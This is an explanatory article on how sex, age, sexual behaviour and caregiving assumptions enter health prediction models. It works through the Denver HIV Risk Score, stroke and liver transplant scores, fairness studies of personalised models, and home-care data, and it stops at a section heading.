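# Sex, Age and Sexual Behaviour in Health Prediction Models: Bias, Fairness and Assumptions About Who Cares for Whom

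## What are health prediction models, and why do they ask about sex, age and sexual behaviour?

A health prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk or need, or to make a recommendation. Health services use these models to decide whom to test for an infection, whom to treat early and how much help to arrange for someone leaving hospital. Many models use age and sex, and some use household circumstances or sexual history, because these are associated with many diseases. These facts also describe the groups a patient belongs to, and the records used to build a model can carry old beliefs about women and men into new decisions.

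The Denver HIV Risk Score is a small example that a nurse could work out on paper. It estimates the chance that a patient has HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, without knowing it. Haukoos, Lyons, Lindsell and colleagues, in *Derivation and validation of the Denver Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk score*, built it from the records of 92,635 patients of a Denver clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, 504 of whom turned out to have HIV. The team started with 48 candidate facts and kept eight. Hsieh, Haukoos and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of an abbreviated version of the Denver HIV Risk Score*, reprinted the points:

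| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Age under 22 or over 60 | 0 |
| Age 22–25 or 55–60 | +4 |
| Age 26–32 or 47–54 | +10 |
| Age 33–46 | +12 |
| Female / male | 0 / +21 |
| Black / Hispanic / white or other | +9 / +3 / 0 |
| Sex with a man | +22 |
| Vaginal intercourse | −10 |
| Receptive anal intercourse | +8 |
| Injection drug use | +9 |
| Past HIV test | −4 |

The total ranges from −14 to 81 and places the patient in one of five groups. When the Denver team tried the score on 22,983 patients at an emergency department in Cincinnati, 0.31% of those with fewer than 20 points had HIV, compared with 0.41% of those with 20 to 29, 0.99% with 30 to 39, 1.59% with 40 to 49 and 3.59% with 50 or more.

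In a hypothetical couple, both people are white and 35. The woman has vaginal intercourse with men, does not inject drugs and has never had an HIV test. She gets 12 points for her age and 22 for sex with a man, and loses 10 for vaginal intercourse, for a total of 24. Her boyfriend gets 12 for his age and 21 for being male, and also loses 10, for a total of 23. Both are in the same risk group. A man of 35 who has receptive anal intercourse with men scores 63 and is in the highest risk group. If the woman were Black, her total would be 33 and she would move up a group, even though her behaviour was the same.

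### From old records to a decision

A health prediction model learns from past patients whose outcomes have been recorded. Its inputs are called predictors, and the outcome it learns to predict is called its label. The label for the Denver score was a new HIV diagnosis. A label can differ from what the model's users care about. For HIV the difference may be small, because a blood test reliably shows whether a person who takes it is infected. The difference can be large for an outcome such as "needs help at home", because the record may show only the help that somebody arranged.

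Developers then look for the weights on the predictors that best reproduce the labels, and use those weights to give each new patient a score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which a patient is due for some action. With the Denver score, patients who score 30 points or more are usually offered a test.

In a trial at four American emergency departments, *Comparison of HIV Screening Strategies in the Emergency Department*, Haukoos, Lyons and colleagues (2021) built this whole process into the hospitals' software. The electronic health record calculated the score automatically. If it was 30 or higher, the software prompted the nurse at the entrance to tell the patient that they would be tested for HIV unless they declined. Patients who scored below 30 were not tested. The score reached 30 in 13,883 of 25,453 visits (54.5%), which led to 4,488 tests and seven new diagnoses.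 In a comparison group, nurses told every patient about the test, whatever their risk, and 6,744 tests found ten new infections. The difference between seven and ten could easily be due to chance. Using the score took about a third fewer tests, but there is no sign that it found more people with HIV.

Models differ a good deal in how they get from predictors to a score. A points score is the simplest kind, and behind most points scores there is a regression, a formula that a computer fits to the records. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual type is logistic regression:

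log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a predictor and each b is the weight on it. The exponential of a weight is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that predictor is present and the others stay the same. In *Developing HIV risk prediction tools in four African settings*, the odds of HIV were 5.18 times as high for people aged 35 and over as for those aged 18 to 24. Developers scale and round the weights to get points.

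Machine learning is a looser family of methods in which the computer also works out which predictors matter and how they combine. The same fact may then raise the estimated risk for young people but not for old people. *Machine Learning to Identify Persons at High-Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Acquisition* (2019) applied such methods in rural Kenya and Uganda, a region where earlier HIV scores had used the usual points system. With electronic health records, the number of predictors can grow large. Permanente, the doctors' side of the American health system Kaiser Permanente, describes an HIV model whose developers considered 81 variables from the record and kept 44. The model classed 2.2% of the population as being at high or very high risk, and 38.6% of new infections over the next three years occurred in that group.

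A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to continue a passage with likely words. A clinician can type in a case and ask for a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Nobody chooses the model's predictors, so any detail in the description may affect the answer, including "he" or "her husband", and there is no table of points for looking up how much.

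### The terms for judging a model

The counts below are invented. A model estimates the risk of an infection in 1,000 people and flags 250 of them for a test. All 1,000 then take the test, which shows who is infected.

| | Infected | Not infected | All | Average risk the model estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 | 28% |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 | 4% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

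Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have an infection, and a model flags 70 of them along with 180 of the 900 uninfected people. The base rate, or the share of the group with the infection, is 10%. Sensitivity, the share of infected people whom the model flags, is 70%. The false positive rate, the share of uninfected people whom it flags, is 20%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are infected, is 70 of 250, or 28%. Auditors who ask whether a model is fair to women and men mostly compare these shares between the two groups.

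Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. The invented model is well calibrated, at least in these two broad groups. It estimated an average risk of 28% for the flagged people, and 28% of them had the infection. For the rest, it estimated an average of 4%, and 30 in 750 had the infection, which is also 4%. If it had estimated 14% for the flagged group and still flagged the same 250 people, its sensitivity, false positive rate and predictive value would not change, but doctors would see half the true risk for that group.

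The same calculation can be done for the Denver score in Cincinnati. With the threshold at 30, the score flagged 5,524 of the 22,983 patients, or 24%. It flagged 105 of the 168 people with HIV, a sensitivity of 63%, and 5,419 of the 22,815 without it, a false positive rate of 24%. Both rates are fairly close to the invented model's, but the positive predictive value is 1.9% because the base rate in Cincinnati was 0.73% rather than 10%. This means that about two in a hundred flagged patients had HIV, which is acceptable when flagged patients get a blood test but would not be if they were given a risky drug.

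Raising the threshold from 30 to 40 would have cut the share of people flagged to 13% and the sensitivity to 48%. At 30, the score put 17,459 people at low risk, of whom 63 (0.36%) were infected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, considers routine testing worthwhile when at least 0.1% of tests find an infection. By that measure, the patients scored as low risk were worth testing too.

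The share of people flagged in Cincinnati was also less than half of the 54.5% flagged in the later trial, which used the same threshold. This is probably partly because the trial used a shortened score with six predictors. The shortened score left out vaginal intercourse, so most heterosexual adults no longer lost ten points.

### Why age, sex and sexual behaviour

Age and sex are easy for developers to obtain, because hospital records nearly always include both and patients can readily state them. Much of the data used in medical models is similarly a by-product of routine care. *Sex Trouble* (2022), an essay on sex and gender in medical machine learning, refers to the "exhaust" of everyday contact between doctors and patients, and describes the relation between the sex field and people's actual bodies as "contingent and complicated".

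Age and sex also correlate with many other things. Older people have had longer to fall ill. Women and men differ on average in hormones and body size, but also in their jobs, their habits and how soon they see a doctor. A model cannot separate these differences, so sex becomes a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for something unmeasured. The 21 points for being male in the Denver score presumably stand in for things about men's partners and lives in Denver that the other seven questions did not capture, since being male does not by itself give anyone HIV.

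The link between sex and HIV risk can be reversed elsewhere. In the four African settings, the odds of HIV were, if anything, higher for women (odds ratio 1.71). The evidence for that was weak (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 3.03), but using Denver's 21 points for men there would very likely have identified the wrong people. *Development and Validation of a Sociodemographic and Behavioral Characteristics-Based Risk-Score Algorithm*, by a Kenyan team, has separate scores for men and women instead of a single number for sex. Age, occupation and marital status count in both, but circumcision counts only in the men's score and polygamous marriage only in the women's.

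Sexual behaviour is closer to the cause of infection, since HIV spreads mainly through sex. In the African study, unprotected anal sex between men in the previous three months was associated with nearly 12 times the odds of infection. Hsieh and colleagues point out that patients and staff may find questions about sexual behaviour sensitive, and that a busy emergency department cannot always ask them. Their own data, from 15,184 patients at two Baltimore emergency departments, did not include information on vaginal or anal intercourse. Interviewers had recorded sex with men consistently for male and transgender patients but not for women.

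The team's choice of how to fill the gap changed the results. With the answers as recorded, 58% of patients scored at least 30 points, and this group included 81% of the new infections. When the team instead assumed that every woman had sex with men and gave each one the 22 points, 73% of patients scored at least 30, and this group included 96% of the infections.

The team also tested the score without any of the sexual questions. This version flagged 33% of patients and caught 63% of the infections. The usual overall measure is the area under the curve, the probability that the score ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The area was 0.70 with the answers as recorded and 0.72 without the sexual questions.

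Without the sexual questions, any man aged 26 to 54 who has never had an HIV test reaches the 30-point threshold under the published scoring. A woman reaches it only if she is Black, aged 33 to 46, injects drugs and has never been tested. A developer who drops the awkward questions and keeps the easy ones may lose little overall accuracy while making sex the main factor in who gets a test.

### How common sex is as an input

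MDCalc is a website of medical calculators drawn from published research, and millions of clinicians use it. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, examined the 690 tools it held in March 2023. The typical tool had five predictors. Age was the most common, appearing in 32.6% of tools. Sex was also common, though it tended to have little influence on the result. The patients whose data was used to develop the tools were 55% male on average.

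Two reviews from 2026 counted the clinical tools that include sex as a variable and reached different totals. Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026), in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, found it in 112 of 602 MDCalc tools (18.6%). Fewer than half of the 112 gave any justification for including sex when they were first developed, and developers had updated only five since. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, found it in 84 of 821 tools (10.2%).

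The growth of the site cannot explain this, because the longer list produced the smaller count. The counting rules probably explain more. Deb and colleagues counted a tool if it had an input labelled sex or gender, or if its calculation used categories such as male and female. Davis and colleagues counted tools in which being male or female adds points directly, as in the Denver score, and tools in which sex determines how to read another input. An invented example of the second kind is a calculator that gives a point for "low haemoglobin", with a lower cut-off for women, but has no input for sex. The rules used by Davis and colleagues would include such a tool, but Deb and colleagues could easily miss it. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, because the two teams also worked from different lists.

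All 84 tools in the review by Deb and colleagues offered two options for sex or gender, and in 83 of them the options were male and female. Fifteen tools, including the Denver score, labelled the field "gender" but offered "male" and "female". Of the 70 original papers that mentioned sex or gender, 55 took the information from health records and 13 from patients' own reports. Deb and colleagues did not test whether the inconsistent labels change any patient's result.

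Some details of a calculator clearly change a patient's score. MDCalc's *Denver HIV Risk Score* has made race optional, so the invented Black woman of 35 would fall from 33 points to 24 if her doctor left it blank. MDCalc also has the user pick only the sexual practice with the highest score, while the original adds them all up. If her doctor picks sex with a man, she keeps the 22 points for it and loses none for vaginal intercourse, which gives her 34 without her race and puts her over the threshold again. Beside the score, MDCalc gives the CDC's advice that everyone between 13 and 64 should have an HIV test at least once. By that advice, a woman who has never had one should be tested whatever her score.

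A group average can be accurate and can benefit a patient by helping to estimate their risk. It can also reflect how doctors, families and institutions have treated people in that group, and a model that learns from it reproduces that treatment in its predictions.

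## What does the sex field measure, and when does it improve a prediction?

Most health records have one field for sex, containing an M or an F. The letter may come from a birth certificate, an insurance card or what the patient told a clerk. In *Sex Trouble*, Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano list what it can stand for. It may be sex assigned at birth, usually decided by looking at a newborn's genitals; legal sex, which can differ between one person's passport and driving licence; administrative gender, the value a hospital uses for billing; or the patient's own gender identity. Doctors and researchers then infer more from the letter, such as a set of organs, a hormone level or a role in the family.

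Albert and Delano name three mistakes that follow from this. One of them, sex confusion, is using the field without working out what it means in a particular dataset. Before records had a separate field for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed their recorded sex so that doctors would treat them with respect. What an F meant at a given hospital could then depend on the local rules for changing a name, and could change when those rules changed.

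Sex obsession is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the fact that matters most. Albert and Delano's example is a study of people with early heart disease, in which Pelletier and colleagues built a gender score from the traits that predicted whether a patient was male or female. This method assumes that sex and gender go together, although the patients' scores varied widely within each sex.

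Sex/gender slippage is treating sex and gender as interchangeable. Ancochea and colleagues used Spanish hospital records to study how doctors diagnosed and treated COVID-19 in men and women. They seem to have taken sex from the demographic field, but they explained the differences partly by women's childcare duties and partly by ovarian hormones, neither of which that field records.

The sex field is a rough guide even for patients whose birth certificate, body and identity all agree. Women before and after menopause are both recorded as F, although their oestrogen levels differ. Albert and Delano write that sex is "more like 'family history' than it is like 'age'". How useful sex is as a proxy depends on what the recorded letter correlates with in the data. Two scores in everyday use are good test cases, because their maintainers changed them in opposite directions little more than a year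 apart.

### A stroke score that lost its point for women

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors want to avoid giving them to patients at very low risk of stroke.

CHA2DS2-VASc is the usual points score for predicting stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease (such as a past heart attack) and an age of 65 to 74. It gives two points each for an age of 75 or more and for a past stroke. Women get one extra point, which researchers added because older studies had found more strokes among women with atrial fibrillation than among men with the condition.

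A later Swedish study found that women under 65 with no other risk factor had no more strokes than men. Guideline writers therefore kept the point for female sex but set a higher score threshold for recommending treatment to women than to men. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) proposed a version without sex, called CHA2DS2-VA, with the same thresholds for everyone.

| Advice on anticoagulants | Old score, men | Old score, women | New score, everybody |
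|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Should be considered | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Recommended | 2 or more | 3 or more | 2 or more |

A hypothetical woman of 68 with high blood pressure had 3 points under the old score and has 2 under the new one, and the advice under both is to treat her. A man of the same age with high blood pressure has 2 points under both. The woman's higher treatment threshold cancelled out her extra point, which was one of the ESC's reasons for dropping the point. The ESC also reasoned that sex changes the effect of other risks, in a way that depends on age, and is not a risk factor by itself; that the point complicated practice; and that it left out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones. The ESC graded the evidence for its new thresholds C, which means they rest on expert consensus.

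Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, followed 144,879 Finnish patients for up to a year after their first diagnosis, or until they started anticoagulants, and recorded 3,936 strokes. They sorted the patients into three bands, divided at a stroke risk of 1% and 2% a year, once with sex in the score and once without it. They then compared the two sortings with an index. When sex is removed, the index adds the net share of patients with strokes who move to a higher band and the net share of patients without strokes who move to a lower one. Zero means no difference. The index was −0.118 in 2007–2008, which favours the score with sex, and +0.070 in 2017–2018, which favours the score without it.

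Over the same decade, Finnish women's excess risk of stroke shrank until it was no longer detectable. A change in treatment complicates the comparison, because the share of patients who started anticoagulants during follow-up rose from about 20% in 2007–2008 to 68% in 2017–2018. The later figures therefore come from a smaller, more selected group of untreated patients, and women and men may have ended up in that group for different reasons.

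Results from British records are more mixed. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* (Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues, 2024) studied 126,428 patients who were not on anticoagulants between 1998 and 2016. The scores with and without sex ranked patients equally well, with a concordance (the equivalent of the area under the curve when follow-up times differ) of 0.69. Women and men at low or moderate risk had similar stroke rates. Among high-risk patients, women had more strokes than men, so the score without sex understates these women's risk. They get the same advice with either score because they are already over the treatment threshold. Dropping sex appeared to improve the sorting of patients at low and moderate risk, but that result could easily be chance (index 0.111, 95% confidence interval −0.058 to 0.174).

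A doctor who followed the old guidelines exactly would treat the same women under either score, but one who used a threshold of 2 for everybody would treat fewer women without the sex point. A woman of 60 with high blood pressure and no other risk factor had 2 points and now has 1, so treatment for her changes from "recommended" to "should be considered". In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, 11 of 81 women who had atrial fibrillation and a stroke scored 1 or less without the sex point, compared with 1 of 80 men. In *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation*, a study of 3,370 new patients, only 3.2% of women fell below 2 points. Their average age was about 81, and anyone aged 75 or over gets 2 points for age alone.

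Some doctors would have kept the point for female sex. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review of the evidence, gives two reasons for this, which are that doctors undertreat women and that women have risks of their own, including high blood pressure in pregnancy, menopause and hormone replacement therapy. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*, a study of a worldwide registry, found that women were less likely than men to be on anticoagulants even after adjustment for the other items in the score. But the point can do little about undertreatment because the thresholds cancel it out, and doctors can ask about pregnancy and hormone therapy directly.

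### A liver score that gained points for women

There are fewer donor livers than people who need one. Since 2002 the United States has offered them first to the patients most likely to die soon, using the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 based on blood tests. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. A high level adds points because creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, which often happens in advanced liver disease.

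Women have less muscle than men on average, so they make less creatinine. When a woman and a man have equally damaged kidneys, her creatinine is usually lower and she gets fewer points on the MELD score. The version in use until 2023 understated women's risk of death by up to 2.4 points. Women's disadvantage in getting a transplant did not exist before MELD, according to *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*.

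In *MELD 3.0*, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) refitted the score on every candidate who joined the American waiting list from 2016 to 2018. They added sex and albumin (a blood protein made by the liver), changed the weights and limited how much creatinine could count. Every woman now gets 1.33 extra points. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from a concordance of 0.862 to 0.869, but a net 8.8% of the patients who died moved up to a higher tier, where they would have had a better chance of a transplant. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men. When Kim and colleagues simulated the waiting list, the new score led to 7,788 deaths instead of 7,850, a reduction of less than 1%.

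The United States adopted MELD 3.0 in July 2023. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) published these rates, each per 100 person-years on the waiting list (100 people waiting for a year, or 200 waiting for six months):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants, women | 93 | 106 |
| Transplants, men | 104 | 101 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, women | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, men | 17.8 | 17.5 |

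Women's access to transplants improved a lot, but deaths fell much less. Allison Kwong of Stanford, who helped develop the score, told Hep, a magazine about liver disease, that after the change women still had a median score of 29 when they got a liver, compared with 26 for men.

Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*. They compared 11,463 candidates who joined the list before the change with 15,619 who joined after it. Survival at 180 days was 92.94% for women and 93.89% for men before the change, and 92.26% and 92.77% after it. They conclude that the new score failed to close the gap. The gap shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, but most of the confidence intervals are more than a point wide, so the data are consistent with either a real improvement or none. Di Napoli and colleagues also stop following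 patients who leave the list for any reason, whereas the SRTR counts removal for being too sick together with death.

Creatinine probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. Many donor livers are too big for small patients, and women under 166 cm are more likely to die while waiting. Women are also less likely to get the extra points that the system gives for some conditions, such as liver cancer, which is more common in men.

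Because of the new points, the transplant network had to decide what its sex field was for. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reply* that the network replaced the field "Gender" with "Birth sex" and added another called "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". The second name is clumsy, but anyone who reads the record knows what the entry does. The right entry is still not obvious for a transgender candidate whose hormone treatment has changed how much muscle they have.

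### Correcting a measurement and standing in for a cause

The case for giving women extra points in the liver score rests mostly on an explanation that researchers can check. Creatinine depends on muscle as well as on the kidneys, so the test reads too low for the average woman, and the points make up for this. If a hospital measured kidney function in a way that did not depend on muscle, the need for the points should shrink. Di Napoli and colleagues suggest something close to this, replacing creatinine with an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization*, a study of German patients, tried correcting women's creatinine values before putting them into the formula. It concludes that this takes more work than using MELD 3.0, but that either method may partly solve the problem.

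Nobody had a similar explanation for the stroke point. Women had more strokes than men with the same other risk factors, and the point reflected that difference. Age may explain some of it. The score gives 2 points to everyone aged 75 or over, so a man of 76 and a woman of 88 get the same points for age. In the British data, the average age of patients not on anticoagulants was 80.4 for women and 74.5 for men. When Yoshimura and colleagues adjusted for age and the score, women's excess risk shrank, and in some years it was no longer statistically significant.

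An unexplained risk factor can become less accurate when its underlying causes change, which is roughly what happened in Finland. A correction for muscle mass should stay accurate for longer, because health policy does not change how muscle produces creatinine.

The distinction between the two scores is not sharp, however, because the 1.33 points also came from a regression and so reflect everything that went with being female on the American waiting list. According to Di Napoli and colleagues, Kim's team also considered height, but chose sex because its effect was larger and more consistent. Some of the 1.33 points may therefore reflect body size. Every woman gets them, including a tall, muscular woman whose creatinine is a reasonably good measure of her kidney function.

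Creatinine cannot be the whole explanation. The claim that women had no disadvantage before MELD seems too strong, because *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below it afterwards. On those figures, MELD widened an existing gap.

### What happens when a model adds sex, or splits by it

A developer can find out whether sex helps by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the two group by group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned this into a test with two conditions. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model trained without the personal details. It should also do at least as well as it would if its members gave another group's details. If R(h) is the error rate of model h in group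 g, the conditions are:

R(h₀) − R(h_g) ≥ 0 and R(h_g′) − R(h_g) ≥ 0

h₀ is the model without the details, h_g is the model with the group's true details, and h_g′ is the same model with another group's details.

The team tried this on 1,152 people in a dataset on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. These are the error rates on the training data:

| Group | People | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
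|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everybody | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Young women gained most, while young men and older women did worse. The groups are small, so the losses amount to about one young man and three older women. But Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the same two groups also did worse on test data.

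They explain how this can happen with an invented set of 101 people. All the young men and older women have a disease, and none of the young women or older men do. A simple points model adds one score for being young and another for being female. Both scores must be high for the model to flag the young men and the older women. Young women get both scores, so the model wrongly flags all 24 of them. A model without age and sex does best by flagging nobody, which is wrong for 50 people. Adding age and sex cuts the errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women whom the model without age and sex classified correctly.

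The team then trained nine models on each of six clinical datasets, which had between 181 and 25,366 patients. The personal attributes were age and sex in five datasets, and age and HIV status in the sixth. With the usual method, a logistic regression with one weight per attribute, at least one group had a significantly worse error rate in four of the six datasets.

A separate model for each group avoids the problem of adding up points, but it has less data to learn from. On the sleep apnoea test data, separate models cut the overall error by 7.0 percentage points compared with leaving out age and sex, but error rose by 7.8 points for the group that fared worst. Every method made predictions worse for some group in at least one dataset. The team advises checking whether any group loses out and, if one does, giving it the predictions of whichever model serves it best.

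Markus (2025), in *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, compared one model for everybody with separate models for women and men, using Dutch general practice records. One task was to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days (44,938 patients), and the other was to predict dementia within five years in people aged 55 to 84 (30,985 patients). Markus used two methods, a logistic regression that drops weak predictors and a method that combines many small decision trees, and tested the models on a quarter of the patients. The area under the curve was:

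| | One model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, regression | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Readmission, trees | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Dementia, regression | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| Dementia, trees | 0.833 | 0.808 |

Separate models for women and men were no better than the single model at either task, and they had larger gaps between the sexes in sensitivity and false positive rate, especially for dementia. Lack of data is a likely reason. Only 2.3% of the dementia group developed the disease, so the single model had roughly 530 cases to learn from and each separate model had about half that. The single model could use sex as a predictor, so the experiment did not test leaving it out. It also used only one database, and Markus gives no confidence intervals.

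Even when every group benefits, it may be impossible to show this. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derived a lower limit on how often any statistical test of whether every group benefits will be wrong. The limit depends on the size of the groups, the number of personal attributes and the size of the benefit being tested for. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. A hypothetical hospital that divides 1,000 test patients by sex, by age over or under 65 and by whether they live alone has eight groups averaging 125 people. If the model's true error rate is 20%, chance alone will commonly move the measured rate in such a group by three or four points, so a real increase of two points would be hard to detect. Cornelis and colleagues found real datasets in which no test could settle whether each group benefited.

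They also show that adding a personal attribute can make the software's explanations better or worse even when every prediction stays the same. A doctor who sees "sex" at the top of a list of reasons may take it for a cause.

### Separate models for Alzheimer's disease

*Sex in the medical machine* (Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues, 2025) examines three projects that used separate "pink" and "blue" algorithms for women and men in research on Alzheimer's disease. Ichikawa and colleagues argue that putting a two-way sex variable into such models hides that scientists disagree about sex differences in the disease, that social conditions contribute to it, and that sex is not a simple pair of categories. Even if the developers only want a good prediction and make no claim about causes, they think readers will still tend to see the result as a fact about female and male biology.

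Sex could stand in for schooling in a model that predicts dementia, for example. In many countries, women now in their eighties had less schooling than men of the same age, and people with less schooling have higher rates of dementia. If a model includes sex but not schooling, the sex field will capture some of the effect of schooling. The model's predictions may be good, but a researcher who looks for the cause of that effect in hormones will miss it. The model also won't show that the risk might be different for women born later.

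Leaving sex out can make a model less accurate, and women can be the ones harmed. The sleep apnoea model was wrong about 38% of the young women without age and sex, and about 27% with them. Cornelis and colleagues cite several studies in which heart-risk models did better when they included sex. In the liver score, the formula without sex put women too far down the waiting list.

This reply is a stronger argument for including sex in a model than for building separate models for women and men. In Markus's results, a separate model did not improve prediction for women, whose area under the curve was 0.838 with the shared regression and 0.837 with the separate one. Those results come from routine records and cover dementia in general, so they do not settle the question for Alzheimer's disease. If they hold elsewhere, developers can drop separate models with little loss of accuracy. They could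 then keep sex in a single model, add direct measures such as schooling and hormone treatment, and publish how much of the weight on sex remains.

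## How do assumptions about who looks after whom get into health data?

Whether a patient gets help with washing or cooking depends partly on other people, for example on whether the patient's wife can provide it or an official thinks she should. Health services record that help under the patient's name, and a developer can later use it as a label for how much help the patient needs.

Unpaid care is help with daily life from family or friends, and paid care is help from paid workers. Paid care leaves payment records, but unpaid care leaves very little trace, so researchers have to measure it by asking people.

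In an invented example, two men of 80 have had the same stroke, and each needs two hours of help a day. One lives alone, and the health service sends him a care worker for 14 hours a week. The other is married, and an official decides that his wife can look after him, so he gets no worker and his record shows zero hours. Both records correctly show what the service provided, but a developer who treats the hours as a measure of need will conclude that the married man needs no help. The official's care assumption, a belief about which relative will look after a patient, is now part of the data.

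### Hours of help in an American survey

Katz, Kabeto and Langa measured both kinds of care in *Gender disparities in the receipt of home care for elderly people* (2000). They used a 1993 survey of 7,443 Americans aged 70 or over who lived outside institutions, including 4,538 women. Of everyone surveyed, 3,109 had trouble with at least one everyday task. Researchers usually divide these tasks into activities of daily living, which are basic tasks like washing, dressing and eating, and instrumental activities of daily living, which are needed to run a household, such as cooking, shopping and handling money.

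| People with a disability | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 45.4% | 16.8% |
| Living with a spouse | 27.8% | 73.6% |
| Unpaid care, hours a week | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Unpaid care if married, hours a week | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Paid care, hours a week | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Women were much more likely to live alone, but that cannot fully explain why they got less help, because the gap was widest among married people. Married women with disabilities got 11.4 fewer hours of unpaid care a week than married men with disabilities. They also got slightly fewer hours than the average for all the women, so having a husband at home did not, on average, bring them extra help. Wives did most of the caring for the men, and children did most of it for the women. More than 80% of those children were daughters.

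Women got 5.5 fewer unpaid hours of care a week than men and only 0.7 more paid hours. If a developer used paid hours as the label, women would seem to need slightly more help than men. If the developer used total hours, women would seem to need less (18.5 hours against 23.3), although Katz and colleagues compared people who all had a disability and adjusted for other differences between them. Neither label measures need, because paid hours leave out the care that wives give and total hours count help that women went without as help they did not need.

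### A Dutch rule about households

From 2003, the Dutch agency that decided who could have home care under the national insurance scheme applied a written rule about "usual care", the everyday care that people who share a household can be expected to give each other. If a household member was physically and mentally able, assessors expected that person to help with things like getting out to visit family, and with washing and dressing if the need would last no more than three months. This applied even if the person was unwilling or the two of them did not get on. The rule did not cover nursing or permanent personal care. Municipalities took over responsibility for help with housework in 2007, and 85% of them adopted the same rule.

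The rule treats husbands and wives alike. In *Older adults' networks and public care receipt*, Schenk, Dykstra and colleagues (2014) examined who received publicly funded care while the rule was in use. They linked a family survey, with interviews in 2002–2004 and 2006–2007, to the national care register. The main analysis covered about 230 men and 260 women aged 65 to 79, all with adult children. At the first interview, 19% of the women and 2% of the men were receiving public care. Schenk's doctoral thesis describes the study in full.

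The team used a logistic regression that adjusted for age, income, education and self-rated health. The odds of getting public care were 0.13 times as high for men with a partner as for men without one. For women, the odds ratio was 0.77. If 20% of both men and women without a partner got public care, about 3% of men and 16% of women with a partner would get it.

A further analysis covered only people already getting public care, 132 men and 282 women at the first interview. It compared unskilled help, such as washing and dressing, with skilled care, such as nursing. Men with a partner had a tenth of the odds of getting unskilled help that men without one had. For women, a partner made almost no difference, with an odds ratio of about 0.8. Regular help with housework from a son or daughter was not associated with public care in either analysis. The rule required nothing of children who lived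 elsewhere, but the survey also asked about two children at most and must have missed some of the help.

Schenk and colleagues offer several explanations. Wives may provide more care than husbands, though the team only inferred partners' care from whether there was a partner. Husbands may be more willing to tell an assessor that they can't cope, or may believe they lack the skills. Or assessors may assume that wives can cope but doubt that husbands can. Paid work is unlikely to be the reason, since nearly everyone in the study had retired.

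The study cannot tell these explanations apart, and its lack of data on the partners' health and age is a serious gap. Husbands are usually older than their wives, so more of them may have been too frail to help, and an assessor who sent a care worker to a woman with a frail husband of 85 was applying the rule correctly. The 0.13 is also a rough estimate because it rests on very few men. Two per cent of 232 men is about five people, and at the second interview the figure was about fourteen. The analysis of people already getting care points the same way and includes many more men receiving it, 132 at the first interview, but it did not adjust for health.

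If wives do more of the caring, the register leaves out both that work and their husbands' needs. If assessors assume that wives can cope, some of these couples went without help that a man caring for his wife would have got. The register entry is the same either way, and a model trained on it would learn that men with wives need little care.

### Sex as a stand-in for a partner

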